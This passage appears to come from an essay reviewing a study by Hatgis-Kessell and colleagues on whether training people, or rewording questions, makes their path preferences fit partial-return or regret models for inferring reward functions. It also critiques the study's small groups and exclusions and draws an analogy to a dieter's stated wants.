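One possible rule, *partial return*, counts only the points collected along the path. The other, based on regret, measures how far the path falls short of the best possible play. Suppose one path ends two points ahead of another but leaves the van six moves further from the destination, and each move loses a point. The first path is better under partial return, but it is four points worse under the regret rule.

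The researchers tried to move people towards one rule or the other. They displayed the relevant number beside each path, trained people to calculate it, or only reworded the question. The table gives the share of people's choices that each rule predicted correctly:

| Intervention | Rule | Control group | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
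| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training in one game, testing in another | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The first experiment had about 40 people per group, and the others had nine or ten, each of whom compared 50 pairs. The researchers suggest that training in the regret rule didn't carry over to a new game because it tired people out. In another experiment, with tunnels that sent the van to random places, rewording produced no significant shift towards the intended rule, and one wording shifted people towards a rule it wasn't meant to encourage.

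The exclusions are another reason for caution, besides the small groups. The researchers discarded 19 of the 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the rewording experiment, for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the training experiment, they discarded nine of the 19 people in the control group but only one of the 11 trained in the regret rule, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed in more than their training.

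They also removed anyone who ever preferred a path that ended at a sheep to one that didn't. This is sensible in a game with known points, but it relies on the normative assumption that such an answer is always a failure of attention and never a sign that somebody wanted to hit the sheep.

More predictable answers usually led to better reward functions, but not always. When the researchers trained people in partial return and then used that rule to infer the rewards, the results were worse than with untrained people. The researchers conclude that all the training interventions improved the inferred reward functions, but they mark this one as a failure in their summary table. They blame missing comparisons, especially between paths that reach the destination early and paths that don't. When they added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind, the results improved.

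So training can make an assumption about people's answers more accurate. Many conventions work this way. A raised hand at an auction is a bid because everyone there has learned to treat it as one, and an auctioneer who relies on that rule makes few mistakes. But the rule that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made more accurate is about how people answer questions. After training people in partial return, they asked them "which path has the highest score so far?" instead of which path they preferred, and someone can answer that correctly while thinking the other path is better. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7, people trained in partial return averaged 4.2, and those trained in the regret rule averaged 6.3. These ratings may be a better guide to how people judge paths than the trained answers are.

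An observer could train the woman on the diet in the same way, either to say "cake" whenever the cake appeals to her more at that moment or to give the answer she would give at breakfast. Either training might make her answers consistent and easy to use, but the two would produce opposite answers at the party. The observer would know exactly what her words meant, because he had chosen their meaning, but he would still have to decide which of the two answers to act on.

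The researchers say they are trying to change how people express their wants, not the wants themselves. In the game, they could set what people wanted by telling everyone what each object was worth, but nobody can do that for the woman. If she comes out of the training saying she wants the cake, and eats it contentedly, she may have learned to report an old want, acquired a new one, or learned to do as her trainer expects. The third account in the overriding example would describe her in the last of these ways.
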